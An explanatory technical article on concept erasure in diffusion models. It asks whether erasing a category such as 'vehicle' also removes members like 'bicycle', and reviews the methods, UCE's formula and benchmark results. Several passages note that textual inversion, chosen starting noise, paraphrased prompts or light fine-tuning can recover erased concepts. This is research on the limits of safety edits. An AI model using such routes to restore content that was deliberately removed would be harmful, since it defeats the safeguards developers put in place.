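# Does removing a general concept from an AI model also remove its specific instances?

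## Categories, members and the ways a concept is removed

Concept erasure is the practice of changing a trained AI model, or its internal state while it runs, so that it no longer produces or encodes a chosen concept. Developers use it on image generators and language models, usually to remove dangerous, private or copyrighted material. The chosen concept is often general, such as weapons or vehicles, and removing it does not guarantee that its specific instances are removed too.

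*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether removing "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion, an openly available image generator, also stops it from drawing a bicycle. The paper tried six erasure methods, and every edited model still drew a bicycle when asked for one. Earlier evaluations would have missed this because they mostly checked whether a model still responded to the name of the removed concept.

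### Categories, members and taxonomies

A category is a general concept such as "vehicle", and its members are the concepts under it, such as "car" or "bicycle". Research papers also call the pair superclass and subclass, parent and child, hypernym and hyponym or, in *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* (2026), supertype and subtype. A taxonomy links each category to its members by the relation "is a kind of". Members can have members of their own, and a category's descendants are all the concepts below it, at every level.

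Some erasure researchers borrow their taxonomy from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, each standing for one meaning. Its creator, Miller (1995), explained in *WordNet* that the "kind of" relation between entries is transitive, so if a sugar maple is a maple and a maple is a tree, then a sugar maple is a tree. The *bicycle* page in Stanford's catalogue of household objects, which uses WordNet's entries, lists a bicycle as a wheeled vehicle, a wheeled vehicle as a vehicle, and a vehicle as a conveyance. Several steps further up is "entity", which covers everything.

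The same page lists two parents for "wheeled vehicle", "vehicle" and "container", because such vehicles usually have something to carry things in. Following the taxonomy literally would therefore mean that removing containers also removes bicycles. A single word can also name several concepts. Open English Wordnet, a continuation of the Princeton database, lists "bike" as both a bicycle and a motorcycle, so an edit that targets the word and one that targets the pedal-driven machine would cover different things.

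Researchers can also build their own taxonomy. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* groups concepts by similarity and uses the language model GPT-4o to name each group. For jay, macaw and bald eagle, it returned "bird". Saha and colleagues sorted everyday objects into 11 categories, then listed variants with a size, colour or material under each object, so "red car" is a descendant of "vehicle". Whether an erasure counts as complete therefore depends partly on which taxonomy the evaluator uses.

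### How the models represent a concept

An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts with a text encoder, a network that turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each word or fragment of a word. The picture begins as random noise, and a second network, the denoiser, removes a little of it at each step. *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (Dai, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 steps. The prompt enters through the denoiser's cross-attention layers, where each patch of the unfinished picture takes up information from the prompt vectors that match it best. *TRACE* (2025) explains that weight matrices in these layers determine how a word affects the picture. Many erasure methods modify these matrices.

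The prompt "a bicycle" yields vectors for "bicycle", and no step looks up the broader category "vehicle" in a taxonomy. An edit aimed at "vehicle" can therefore affect "bicycle" only through whatever the two concepts have in common inside the model.

According to *EraseAnything++* (2026), the older weight edits do not carry over directly to newer systems such as the image generator Flux and the video generator Open-Sora, because these have no separate cross-attention layers and use a different text encoder.

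A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called an activation, which passes to the next layer. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. To test whether activations carry information about a concept, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts, for example, whether the text is about a vehicle. A probe that succeeds on new text shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the model uses it.

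### How developers take a concept out

A developer could retrain the model without the unwanted material or filter its outputs. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that retraining is expensive and filters are easy to get around. Most erasure methods try to avoid both problems.

A weight edit changes the model's stored parameters so that the target's name produces something else. ESD, a well-known method, fine-tunes part of the denoiser until prompts for the target steer the picture away from it. UCE calculates new cross-attention weights directly, without a training run, so that the target's name produces what a replacement concept would have produced, while a list of other concepts keeps its old behaviour. A weight edit is permanent and is saved in the model file. The developer specifies the target by typing in its name.

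Projection changes vectors inside the model without changing its weights. The developer finds a direction along which the concept varies and deletes the part of each activation that lies along it. If the activation for "bicycle" has a component along the "vehicle" direction, projection deletes that component and keeps whatever else distinguishes a bicycle. The image-generation method SAFREE does something similar by moving prompt vectors away from unsafe directions before the vectors reach the denoiser.

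Activation steering adds or subtracts a vector from the activations while the model runs. Projection removes however much of the direction is present, whereas steering shifts the activation by an amount the developer sets, so it can remove too little or too much. *Semantic Surgery* (2025) applies the idea to prompts. It takes the difference between the vector for the unwanted concept and the vector for a neutral text, and subtracts it from the prompt's vector. The size of the subtraction depends on an estimate of how strongly the concept is present, so the method can miss members of a category. Dai and colleagues report that when the target is "mammal", the prompt "a poodle running in the park" still yields a mammal, because the similarity check fails to pick out "poodle".

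Some methods use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an extra network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few learned features, called latents. Researchers label each latent by looking at the inputs that activate it. To remove a concept, they set its latent to zero and rebuild the activation from the remaining latents. SAeUron, for example, edits such features in image generators. Setting the "vehicle" latent to zero affects inputs about bicycles only if those inputs activate it.

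Fine-tuning is the usual way to make a language model unlearn something. The developer assembles a forget set, the material the model should lose, and a retain set, the material it should keep, and trains the model further on both. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) groups the training objectives by what they act on. Some lower the probability of the forget set's text or raise that of a substitute answer, some pull the whole output distribution towards a reference, and some change the hidden-layer activations. A request to forget an entity or a capability usually becomes a request to forget sample texts about it. When the target is a category, whoever writes the samples decides which members the training covers directly and which it must reach by generalisation.

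### What "removed" can mean

A developer who reports that a model has lost "vehicle" may mean only that the model no longer produces a vehicle when a user asks for one by that word. A broader claim is that the model produces no member of the category under any prompt, whether the user types "bicycle", "tram" or a description of two wheels and pedals. An even broader claim is that the model no longer holds the information, which *TRACE* describes as having "no distinguishable representation" of the concept anywhere in the generation process.

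The bicycle example shows that the claim about the name is separate from the claim about members. What a model generates can also differ from what it still knows. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a diffusion model returns a coherent picture even for a string of random letters, so a coherent picture of something else is poor evidence that the model has lost the target concept. The paper distinguishes methods that steer generation away from a concept, which may leave the knowledge intact, from methods that suppress the model's ability to generate the concept at all.

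Their experiments covered ten kinds of object and three art styles in Stable Diffusion. After erasure with UCE, a classifier found the erased concept in 4.4 percent of the images from ordinary prompts. The figure rose to 71.2 percent with Textual Inversion, which uses example images to search for a new prompt vector that reproduces the concept. The use of examples cannot alone explain this rise, because the same search recovered the concept in only 0.6 percent of images from models edited by gradient ascent, a blunter method that trains directly against the concept. Those models had also lost a good deal else, however, which may account for part of the gap. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion by finding starting noise from which models edited with many different erasure methods reproduce images of the erased concept. That noise is not especially improbable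 under the edited models.

The word "unlearning" covers all of these outcomes, which *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) regards as a mistake. The paper wants to reserve the word for a single guarantee, that the updated model is approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without an exactly specified part of the training data. It treats lowering the probability of certain outputs, scrambling internal representations, overwriting a fact, training a model to refuse, and filtering inputs or outputs as different jobs with different guarantees. It grants that not answering is often enough when the only aim is to control what users see. But it objects to treating this as proof that the knowledge is gone, because paraphrased questions, a little more fine-tuning or even quantization (storing the weights at lower precision) can bring the knowledge back.

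The retraining standard is hard to apply to categories, because a category such as "vehicle" doesn't specify which documents to remove. A developer could discard every caption that contains the word "vehicle" and retrain. This would fully satisfy the standard, but the new model could still learn about bicycles from captions that say "bicycle". Yoon and colleagues would answer that removing a category is a matter of policy, so someone has to decide what the model may do. They give the example of bomb-making, where a ban might cover only step-by-step instructions or also the chemistry behind them. This seems right, and it means that a claim to have removed a category is hard to assess until the developer has said which members the category includes and whether the claim concerns outputs or stored information.

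### Members that stay and neighbours that go

Erasing a concept can leave its members in place. It can also destroy concepts that the developer meant to keep, which is known as collateral damage. Saha and colleagues define these two failures using an erase set, which contains the target and everything below it in the tree, and a preserve set, which contains every other concept. An ideal edit would stop all output from the erase set and leave the preserve set untouched. The edited models in their study failed at both. With "bird" erased, they still drew a red bird, and with "blue couch" erased, they could no longer draw a blue chair.

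Removing a concept more thoroughly tends to do more damage to unrelated concepts. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the gradient-ascent models, which resisted the search well, produced recognisable pictures of unrelated concepts only 52.2 percent of the time, compared with 75.0 percent for UCE, whose erased concept was easy to recover. These tests removed single concepts, whereas a category has more members to remove and more related concepts to preserve. Traffic lights and garages, for example, appear in many of the same pictures as vehicles but are not vehicles.

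Removal requests tend to name categories, and which failure matters more depends on who is asking. In safety, the concern is that a member of the category remains, because a model that no longer responds to "explosives" but still gives one working recipe is still unsafe. Broader removal, however, can also take out knowledge worth keeping. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that formulas for toxic molecules follow from high-school chemistry, and that removing all of high-school chemistry would be too much.

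Developers trying to remove copyrighted characters from a model can do harm by removing too much, but they can also easily remove too little. Bogen and colleagues suggest that a developer might have to discard comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue to be sure of removing Spiderman. The image generator CommonCanvas was trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, but it can still produce a recognisable Mickey Mouse, apparently because the data included people's own photographs from places like Disney World.

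Privacy requests usually concern one person rather than a category in WordNet's sense, but they raise the same problem of scope. Article 17 of the European Union's data protection regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. A developer who receives such a request about an image generator must decide whether it covers only portraits of that person or also family photographs, and whether it extends to pictures with the person in the background.

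## How far an edit to an image generator spreads beyond the name it targets

An edit that targets "vehicle" affects "bicycle" only through what the two concepts share inside the model, and how strongly it does so depends on the editing method.

The best-known methods date from 2023 and 2024. Saha and colleagues tested six of them: UCE and ESD, which both appeared in 2023, and MACE, RECE, SPM and AdvUnlearn, which extended or modified those two. Several are still used for comparison. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) runs ESD, UCE and RECE as baselines. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes UCE because it works on any model with linear cross-attention projections, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds a new method on UCE's formula.

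### The UCE formula

*Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) introduced UCE, which edits two matrices in each cross-attention layer. One matrix turns a word's vector into a key, which determines which patches of the picture the word affects. The other turns the vector into a value, the information those patches receive. UCE edits both matrices in the same way, so W can stand for either.

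Take "vehicle" as the target and call its text vector c. Before the edit, the matrix turns it into Wc. The developer chooses a replacement, such as "art" for an artist's name or an empty prompt for nudity. If the replacement's text vector is r, its output is v* = Wr. The aim is a new matrix W* that turns c into v*, while every vector p on a preserve list keeps its old output. UCE chooses the matrix that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

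‖W* c − v*‖² + Σ ‖W* p − Wp‖²

Setting the derivative to zero gives the answer in a single calculation:

W* = (v* cᵀ + Σ Wp pᵀ)(c cᵀ + Σ p pᵀ)⁻¹

Each additional target adds a term like the first to both brackets. The inverse exists only if the vectors in the second bracket span the text space, so UCE adds an artificial preserve vector along each coordinate axis. If these vectors have weight λ, their terms in the second bracket sum to λI, where I is the identity matrix. This acts as a ridge penalty, which discourages any change to W.

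The simplest case has one target and no preserve list apart from the axes:

W* = (v* cᵀ + λW)(c cᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Multiplying both sides by (c cᵀ + λI) and then subtracting W(c cᵀ + λI) leaves

(W* − W)(c cᵀ + λI) = (v* − Wc)cᵀ

Because cᵀ(c cᵀ + λI) equals (λ + ‖c‖²)cᵀ, the bracket on the left only rescales cᵀ. Dividing by that factor gives

W* = W + (v* − Wc)cᵀ / (λ + ‖c‖²)

For the vector x of another prompt, such as "bicycle", the output becomes

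W* x = Wx + (v* − Wc)(c·x) / (λ + ‖c‖²)

The edit therefore shifts every prompt along the same line, from "vehicle" towards the replacement. The size of the shift is proportional to the dot product c·x, which measures the similarity of the two text vectors. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and λ is 0.1, the value used in *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The target then shifts by 1/1.1, or 91 percent, of the full amount, and a member with c·x = 0.3 shifts by 0.3/1.1, or 27 percent.

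Changing λ does not help the edit reach more members. At λ = 0.5, the value for UCE in *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, the two figures fall to 67 and 20 percent. The member's figure is still three tenths of the target's, because that ratio depends only on the text vectors.

Since v* = Wr, the edited matrix gives "bicycle" the output that the original would have given to the vector x + 0.27(r − c). This takes away a little of "vehicle" and adds a little of the replacement, but leaves unchanged whatever distinguishes a bicycle from vehicles in general.

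### How well the simple case describes UCE

The UCE paper's appendix gives the same formula for an edit without a preserve list, and its object-erasure tests used no such list. But the similarity of 0.3 is only an illustration, and real text vectors may not have length 1 (the longer they are, the less λ matters). The percentages describe the output of one matrix, not the share of pictures from which the bicycle disappears. Keys pass through a nonlinear function that weighs the words of the prompt against one another, and the result goes through the rest of the denoiser at every step, so a 27 percent shift could leave the bicycle untouched or visibly distort it.

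A prompt also produces several vectors, and when a name has more than one token, UCE matches only its last token with the last token of the replacement. The text encoder has already mixed information between the words before this edit applies. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the vector for "puppy" with the vector for the end-of-prompt marker, and the model still drew a puppy. An edit to a word's own vector can therefore miss information about the concept in the prompt's other vectors.

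The object tests in the UCE paper at least fit the prediction that the edit affects dissimilar names very little. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object one at a time, including churches, French horns and garbage trucks. On average, a classifier recognised the erased object in 2.6 percent of pictures, down from 78.2 percent. It recognised the other nine objects in 79.8 percent, slightly more than before. None of the ten is a kind of any other, so an edit that affects only the named object scores well, and the results don't show whether erasing an object also erases specific kinds of it.

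### How a preserve list changes the spread

With a preserve list, the c·x in the formula for the shift becomes cᵀM⁻¹x, where M is λI plus the sum of p pᵀ over the preserved vectors p. Multiplying by M⁻¹ shrinks components along the directions that the preserved vectors occupy, so similarity between "bicycle" and "vehicle" along those directions contributes much less to the shift.

Suppose the developer wants to keep "traffic light", and its vector has a similarity of 0.5 to both "vehicle" and "bicycle". The shifts below are shares of the full move from "vehicle" to its replacement, with λ = 0.1 and a weight of 1 on "traffic light".

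| Prompt | Similarity to "vehicle" | No preserve list | "Traffic light" preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| vehicle | 1 | 91% | 89% |
| traffic light | 0.5 | 45% | 5% |
| bicycle | 0.3 | 27% | 8% |

The list does its job, since the traffic light is now almost safe and the target is hardly affected. But it also protects the bicycle, which nobody put on the list. (With other vectors the effect can go the other way. If "bicycle" pointed away from the preserved concept while "vehicle" pointed towards it, the bicycle would shift more than before.)

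Gandikota and colleagues found this kind of protection in practice, though for artists rather than objects. They erased ten artists, varied the number on the preserve list, and measured how much pictures changed in the style of 100 artists who were neither erased nor preserved. With 500 or more artists preserved, those pictures hardly changed.

The researchers considered limited spread a success because they regarded spread as interference, as when an edit that makes doctors female accidentally does the same to teachers. A developer who wants to remove a whole category needs the edit to spread to the category's members. But the concepts that most need preserving are the category's close neighbours, and preserving them may also keep the edit from reaching its members.

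The developer could instead enter every member as a target, which the formula allows. In the UCE paper, removing up to 100 artists at once did little harm to the model. When 500 were removed, a standard score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 31.3 to 21.1. Someone also has to supply the names, so some later methods look members up in a taxonomy.

### ESD and the weights that prompts share

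ESD, short for Erased Stable Diffusion, relies on the fact that the denoiser can predict the noise in an unfinished picture with or without a prompt. The difference between the two predictions is what the prompt contributes. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, train the model to reverse that contribution. If z is the unfinished picture, c is the target prompt and ε_old is the prediction of a frozen copy of the original model, the new prediction should match

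ε_old(z) − η(ε_old(z, c) − ε_old(z))

η sets how strongly the training pushes the model away from the concept. In each round, the model being edited partly generates a picture from the target prompt. The frozen copy then makes its two predictions for that picture, and the training adjusts the edited model towards the combined result. The standard procedure repeats this 1,000 times.

ESD's training uses only the target's name as a prompt, such as "church" or "nudity". It never uses "bicycle" when the target is "vehicle", and it has no loss term that protects other concepts. *CRCE* (2025) describes this as a key limitation, because ESD ignores how concepts relate to one another.

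ESD can still affect other prompts, because they use the same weights. *Mass Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models with Concept Hierarchy* shows that a plain gradient step changes a linear layer's weights by −α g hᵀ, where α is the learning rate, g is the gradient of the training error with respect to the layer's output, and h is the layer's input. The layer's output for another input h′ then shifts in proportion to h·h′. This is the same kind of spread as in UCE, but the inputs differ from layer to layer. The key and value matrices take text vectors, while most of the denoiser takes inputs that describe the unfinished picture, so two prompts with dissimilar text can still overlap if they lead to pictures with similar wheels or roads.

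This proportionality holds only for one step of one layer. Over 1,000 steps, the inputs change as earlier layers change, and ESD's optimiser, Adam, rescales the update to each weight separately. Text similarity alone is therefore not enough to calculate the effect on "bicycle".

Developers can train only the cross-attention layers (ESD-x) or only the others (ESD-u). Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt with the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only in that picture, but self-attention, which passes information between patches of the picture, contributed in both. They recommend ESD-x for a named artist and ESD-u for something like nudity, which must be removed even when the prompt does not mention it. When they erased Van Gogh with ESD-u, parts of his style also disappeared from pictures in the style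 of other artists.

ESD-u therefore looks more promising for removing categories, since it does not depend so directly on the word. But it trains on whatever pictures the model draws for the word "vehicle" alone. If most of them are cars, the edit will presumably affect vans more than bicycles. Benchmark results for "ESD" may not show how well ESD-u removes categories, because *EMMA* (2025), a test of erasure methods, and *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* both use the cross-attention version.

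An experiment with the Eiffel Tower comes close to testing whether erasing a general description also removes a specific instance. Gandikota and colleagues used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases, including "A famous landmark of Paris", and then prompted each edited model for the Eiffel Tower by name. The original model had drawn the tower in 79 of 100 pictures, and the edited models drew it in 38 on average. They conclude that ESD responds to meaning rather than to particular words, which seems fair, although the edited models still drew the tower about half as often as the original. All five phrases also mention Paris, and most describe the tower fairly closely, so they are much more specific to it than "vehicle" is to a bicycle.

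ESD had trouble erasing broad concepts even when the prompt named them directly. After ESD-u had erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54.2 percent of pictures, down from 73.8 percent before the edit. Sometimes the edit removed only the crosses and left the building. Erasing "French horn" also cut recognition of the nine other objects tested from 75.8 to 49.4 percent. Because different prompts use the same weights, an edit can affect unrelated objects even when it leaves part of the target in place.

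A larger η strengthens the edit without making it more selective. Raising η from 1 to 10 increased the share of nudity cases removed from 83 to 92 percent, but it also increased the loss of accuracy on ordinary objects from 7 to 34 percent.

### What the later methods add

MACE extends the edit to the other words in the prompt, so that they produce the same outputs as if a generic term had replaced the target. It then trains a small add-on for each concept to suppress the target phrase's influence on the part of the picture where the concept appears.

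RECE starts with a UCE edit, then calculates which text vector would now come closest to reproducing the target's original output. It erases that vector too and repeats the process. In a test by Gong and colleagues, the pictures showed 66 exposed body parts with RECE, down from 186 with UCE.

*One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents SPM, which adds a correction of the same form as the one-target UCE formula but learns which inputs should trigger it. Its training preserves distant concepts and lets the edit affect close synonyms.

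*Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) introduces AdvUnlearn, which repeatedly searches for altered prompts that bring the concept back and trains against those as well. It edits the text encoder, which changes the prompt vectors before they reach any layer of the denoiser, and uses a retain set to limit damage to other outputs.

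All four methods extend the edit to other ways of evoking the same target, but this doesn't necessarily cover the more specific concepts within it. RECE, for example, looks for vectors that reproduce the output for "vehicle", and the vector for "bicycle" may not be one of them. MACE's criteria require the edit to cover synonyms and allow pictures of an erased concept to default to its broader category. A generic vehicle is therefore an acceptable result after "car" is removed, but the criteria don't specify what should happen to cars after "vehicle" is removed.

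### "Red car" and "car"

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection*, generated varied prompts that all mentioned an airplane and found that a single direction accounted for most of the variation in the prompts' text vectors. An edit along such a direction should reach most prompts that contain the erased word, such as "red car" when a developer erases "car". The prompt "car" doesn't contain the word "vehicle", so how much erasing "vehicle" affects it depends on how similar the text encoder has made the two words' vectors.

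The same gap appears with artists. Chen and colleagues show that the prompt "Starry Night" can still produce Van Gogh's style after an edit has removed "Van Gogh". They argue that earlier methods tend to block keywords instead of removing the whole concept.

SPM sets the strength of its correction to the larger of two values, the text similarity between the prompt and the target or the share of the target's tokens that appear in the prompt. Lyu and colleagues added the token rule because a long prompt ending in "in the style of Van Gogh" had a similarity of only 0.46 to "Van Gogh". When "car" is erased, the prompt "red car" gets the full correction because it contains the whole name, but when "vehicle" is erased, the correction for "car" depends only on text similarity because the two words share no tokens.

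Saha and colleagues' measurements broadly fit this account. The edited models were more likely to still generate a descendant when its text vector was less similar to the target's. After an edit removed an object such as "car", prompts that added a size, colour or material still produced the object in 23 to 35 percent of cases, depending on the method and the classifier, down from about 92 percent before the edit. The models generated members of an erased category, whose names usually lack the erased word, far more often than these modified objects.

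But an edit can fail to remove an object even when the prompt contains the erased word. After SPM erased "car", 81 percent of the pictures for "car" and its variants still showed a car, although the token rule should have applied the correction at full strength. Text similarity helps explain which prompts an edit reaches, but the edit may still be too weak to remove the object.

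## What image generators still draw after a category is erased

The bicycle example comes from Saha and colleagues' Side Effect Evaluation (SEE) benchmark, the most direct test of whether erasing a category also erases its members.

### How the benchmark works

SEE covers 79 everyday objects from MS-COCO, a widely used collection of labelled photographs, with five to ten in each of its 11 categories. The vehicles, for example, are bicycle, car, motorcycle, airplane, bus, train, truck and boat.

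Each object has 64 prompts. One names the object alone, and the others add a size (small, medium or large), a colour (red, green or blue), a material (wooden, rubber or metallic) or some combination of these, up to "a small red wooden car". Across all objects there are 5,056 prompts, and each model produces four images per prompt, or 20,224 in total.

The researchers applied the six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion v1.4 and repeated some of the tests on versions 1.5 and 2.1. To test a category, they erased its name and then prompted the edited model for its members, with and without the added attributes.

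Two kinds of model evaluated the images. CLIP, which scores how well an image matches a text, picked the category name that best matched each image. Three question-answering models (Qwen2.5-VL, BLIP and Florence-2) answered a yes-or-no question about each image, such as "Is there a vehicle in the image?"

### Results by category

The table gives the percentage of images in which CLIP still recognised the erased category when the prompt named one of its members.

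| Erased category | Members | Unedited | UCE | RECE | MACE | SPM | ESD | AdvUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 8 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 95.4 | 91.6 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.2 |
| Outdoor | 5 | 91.0 | 89.5 | 93.3 | 88.9 | 91.2 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| Animal | 10 | 92.6 | 94.8 | 91.9 | 89.7 | 92.7 | 94.2 | 93.1 |
| Accessory | 5 | 91.7 | 81.6 | 75.4 | 77.9 | 79.1 | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| Sports | 10 | 88.3 | 83.4 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 84.5 | 84.8 | 84.0 |
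| Kitchen | 7 | 94.5 | 63.1 | 62.3 | 58.9 | 65.7 | 66.1 | 64.9 |
| Food | 10 | 94.3 | 89.8 | 93.8 | 88.0 | 87.9 | 90.1 | 89.7 |
| Furniture | 6 | 97.0 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 89.4 | 90.6 | 90.1 |
| Electronic | 6 | 86.0 | 81.1 | 78.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 81.2 | 80.4 |
| Appliance | 5 | 91.0 | 90.6 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 91.0 | 90.9 | 90.6 |
| Indoor | 7 | 86.0 | 61.6 | 62.2 | 57.4 | 59.9 | 62.2 | 60.7 |

Erasing "vehicle" had little effect on prompts for specific vehicles, which still produced a vehicle in about 92 to 95 percent of images, compared with 96 percent before. Erasing "animal" had no clear effect, and animals scored slightly higher afterwards with four of the six methods.

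The categories are easier to compare by leak rate, which is how often a concept appears after removal divided by how often it appeared before. Calculated from average scores over all 11 categories, the leak rate is 89 percent for MACE and 91 or 92 percent for the other five methods, so the choice of method made little difference.

In this test, the question-answering models checked only images from UCE, RECE, MACE and SPM, but their results largely matched CLIP's. They detected a vehicle in 89 to 97 percent of the images generated after "vehicle" was erased, depending on the erasure method and the question-answering model.

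The paper miscounts the categories in which more than 80 percent of members survive, giving six in its introduction and eight in its results section. In its table, seven categories exceed 80 percent for all six methods. Accessories and electronics exceed it only for UCE, ESD and AdvUnlearn. The mistake doesn't affect the main finding.

More seriously, the paper never reports how often the edited models still drew a vehicle for the prompt "vehicle". It only shows example pictures in which naming the erased category no longer produces it. Without a rate, it is hard to tell whether an edit removed the category but not its members, or was too weak to remove anything.

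### Why kitchen and indoor objects fell furthest

The score fell from 94.5 percent to between 59 and 66 percent when "kitchen" was erased, and from 86 percent to between 57 and 62 percent when "indoor" was erased. Saha and colleagues don't explain this, so any explanation is conjecture.

One possible explanation is that the model drew these objects badly to begin with. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion got worse at drawing the bell cote and the oboe whichever concept the researchers erased. It had drawn both correctly only about 60 percent of the time before. SEE's fork looks like a similar case, since CLIP recognised it in only 37 percent of the unedited model's images. But CLIP recognised the bed and the toaster in only 38 percent, and furniture and appliances hardly fell after erasure.

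A likelier explanation, though still a guess, is that "kitchen" and "indoor" are places. A spoon is found in a kitchen but is not a kind of kitchen. CLIP may have recognised "kitchen" partly from worktops and cupboards in the background. If so, an edit could remove the room, leave the spoon intact and still lower the score. The yes-or-no question has the same problem if, in the benchmark's template, it is literally whether there is "a kitchen" in the image.

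"Outdoor" is also a place, and its score barely moved. But its members include fire hydrants, stop signs and parking meters, which are hard to draw without a street around them. Asking the judges about the spoon instead of the kitchen would be a simple check.

The drop may also occur only with methods that change the model. Semantic Surgery changes only the prompt vectors. In tests by Dai and colleagues, it left kitchen objects at 29 percent and indoor objects at 31 percent, close to its average of 30 percent across all categories.

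### Variants, neighbours and related terms

The edits worked much better in SEE's other main test, which uses prompts for variants of an erased object, such as "red car" after "car" has been erased. CLIP's score fell from 92.7 percent to between 23.1 percent (RECE) and 34.4 percent (SPM). The four methods that the paper reran on Stable Diffusion v1.5 and v2.1 scored within about a point of these results.

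The contrast with the category test supports the idea that the edits act largely on prompts that contain the erased word. "Sports ball" is the only one of the 79 names that contains the name of its category, so a separate score for it would have been a useful check, but the paper doesn't break the category results down by member.

Shared words can't be the whole explanation, because the edits also damaged objects whose names share no words with the target. After "cup" was erased, CLIP recognised a wine glass in only 41 to 47 percent of the images that should have shown one, down from 91 percent. Across all the concepts that the edits should have preserved, average recognition fell from 92 percent to 67 percent with UCE and to between 53 and 58 percent with the other methods, with larger drops for concepts closer to the target.

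The edits did spread, but more to neighbouring objects than from a category down to its members. This may be because the text encoder places "cup" closer to "wine glass" than "vehicle" to "bicycle". The scoring also differs, since a test of wine glasses counts only wine glasses, while the vehicle test counts any vehicle. Counting any vehicle is right for a developer who wants no vehicles at all, but it makes members look less affected than neighbours. For example, if an edit turned every bicycle into a motorcycle, the vehicle score wouldn't change.

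The damage to neighbours may also be overstated. The UCE paper's own tests found no such loss. *Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) found that UCE reduced recognition of visually similar objects only from 85.0 to 82.7 percent, while the other methods tested reduced it to about 65 percent.

Their benchmark, EraseBench, also provides a useful middle case. For each of ten objects it includes related terms that the edit ought to remove as well. For "cat" these are "kitten", "siamese" and "tabby", none of which contains the word "cat". The table shows how often CLIP still recognised each after the object's name had been erased from Stable Diffusion v1.4. (Receler is a method that trains against adversarial prompts.)

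| Method | Erased object | Related terms | Leak rate of related terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | – |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 76% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 56% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 43% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 42% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 22% |

The related terms survived more often than the erased object itself, but much less often than the members of SEE's categories, which had leak rates of around 90 percent. Neither set of names contains the erased word, so overlap with that word can't explain the gap. The most likely reason is that a kitten is much closer to a cat than a bicycle is to a vehicle in general. The comparison is rough, because EraseBench's terms mix paraphrases with true members and the two benchmarks use different prompts. But it suggests that an edit removes the members of a narrow category more effectively than those of a broad one.

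UCE also still produced the erased object in 42 percent of images in these tests, so it matters that SEE gives no figure for the prompt "vehicle".

### What happens to the adjectives

SEE also tests prompts that mention two objects, such as "an image of a wooden bench and a bird". When the edit removed the bench, the bird sometimes came out wooden. Before any edit, CLIP detected the first object's attribute on the second in 35 percent of images. This rose to 52 percent after editing with UCE and up to 61 percent with SPM.

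The paper traces this to the cross-attention layers, where the word "wooden" acted on the bench before the edit and on the bird afterwards. When an erased horse or couch still appeared, attention to its name tended to be scattered over irrelevant parts of the picture, whereas it stayed concentrated when the object was gone. This is only a correlation, but it could help developers spot failed edits.

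### How reliable the category scores are

CLIP had to assign every picture, even a ruined one, to one of the categories. It might label a street with a smear of metal as a vehicle because no other category fit better.

The paper's figures suggest that CLIP applied category labels loosely. The kitchen category has seven members with equal numbers of prompts, and CLIP recognised a fork in only 37 percent of the unedited model's fork images. If only those fork images had counted as "kitchen", the category could have scored at most (6 × 100 + 37) / 7, or 91 percent. It scored 94.5 percent, so CLIP must have counted some fork images as "kitchen" without recognising a fork in them. The same calculation for furniture, using the bed, gives a maximum of 90 percent, but the actual score was 97. Some of these images may have shown a spoon or a chair, which would be fair to count, but others may have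 shown nothing recognisable.

The question-answering models could answer "no", so their agreement with CLIP is reassuring, but a finer scale would be better. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses one for unsafe images, with a judge that labels each picture as not relevant, safe, partial or full.

The category scores also come mostly from prompts for unusual objects. Only one prompt in 64 asks for a plain bicycle, and the rest ask for things like a small blue rubber one. Some of these may come out as toys, and a developer who bans vehicles may not mean to ban toy cars. The paper doesn't report the plain prompts separately, so its 92 to 95 percent is not the rate for someone who types only "bicycle".

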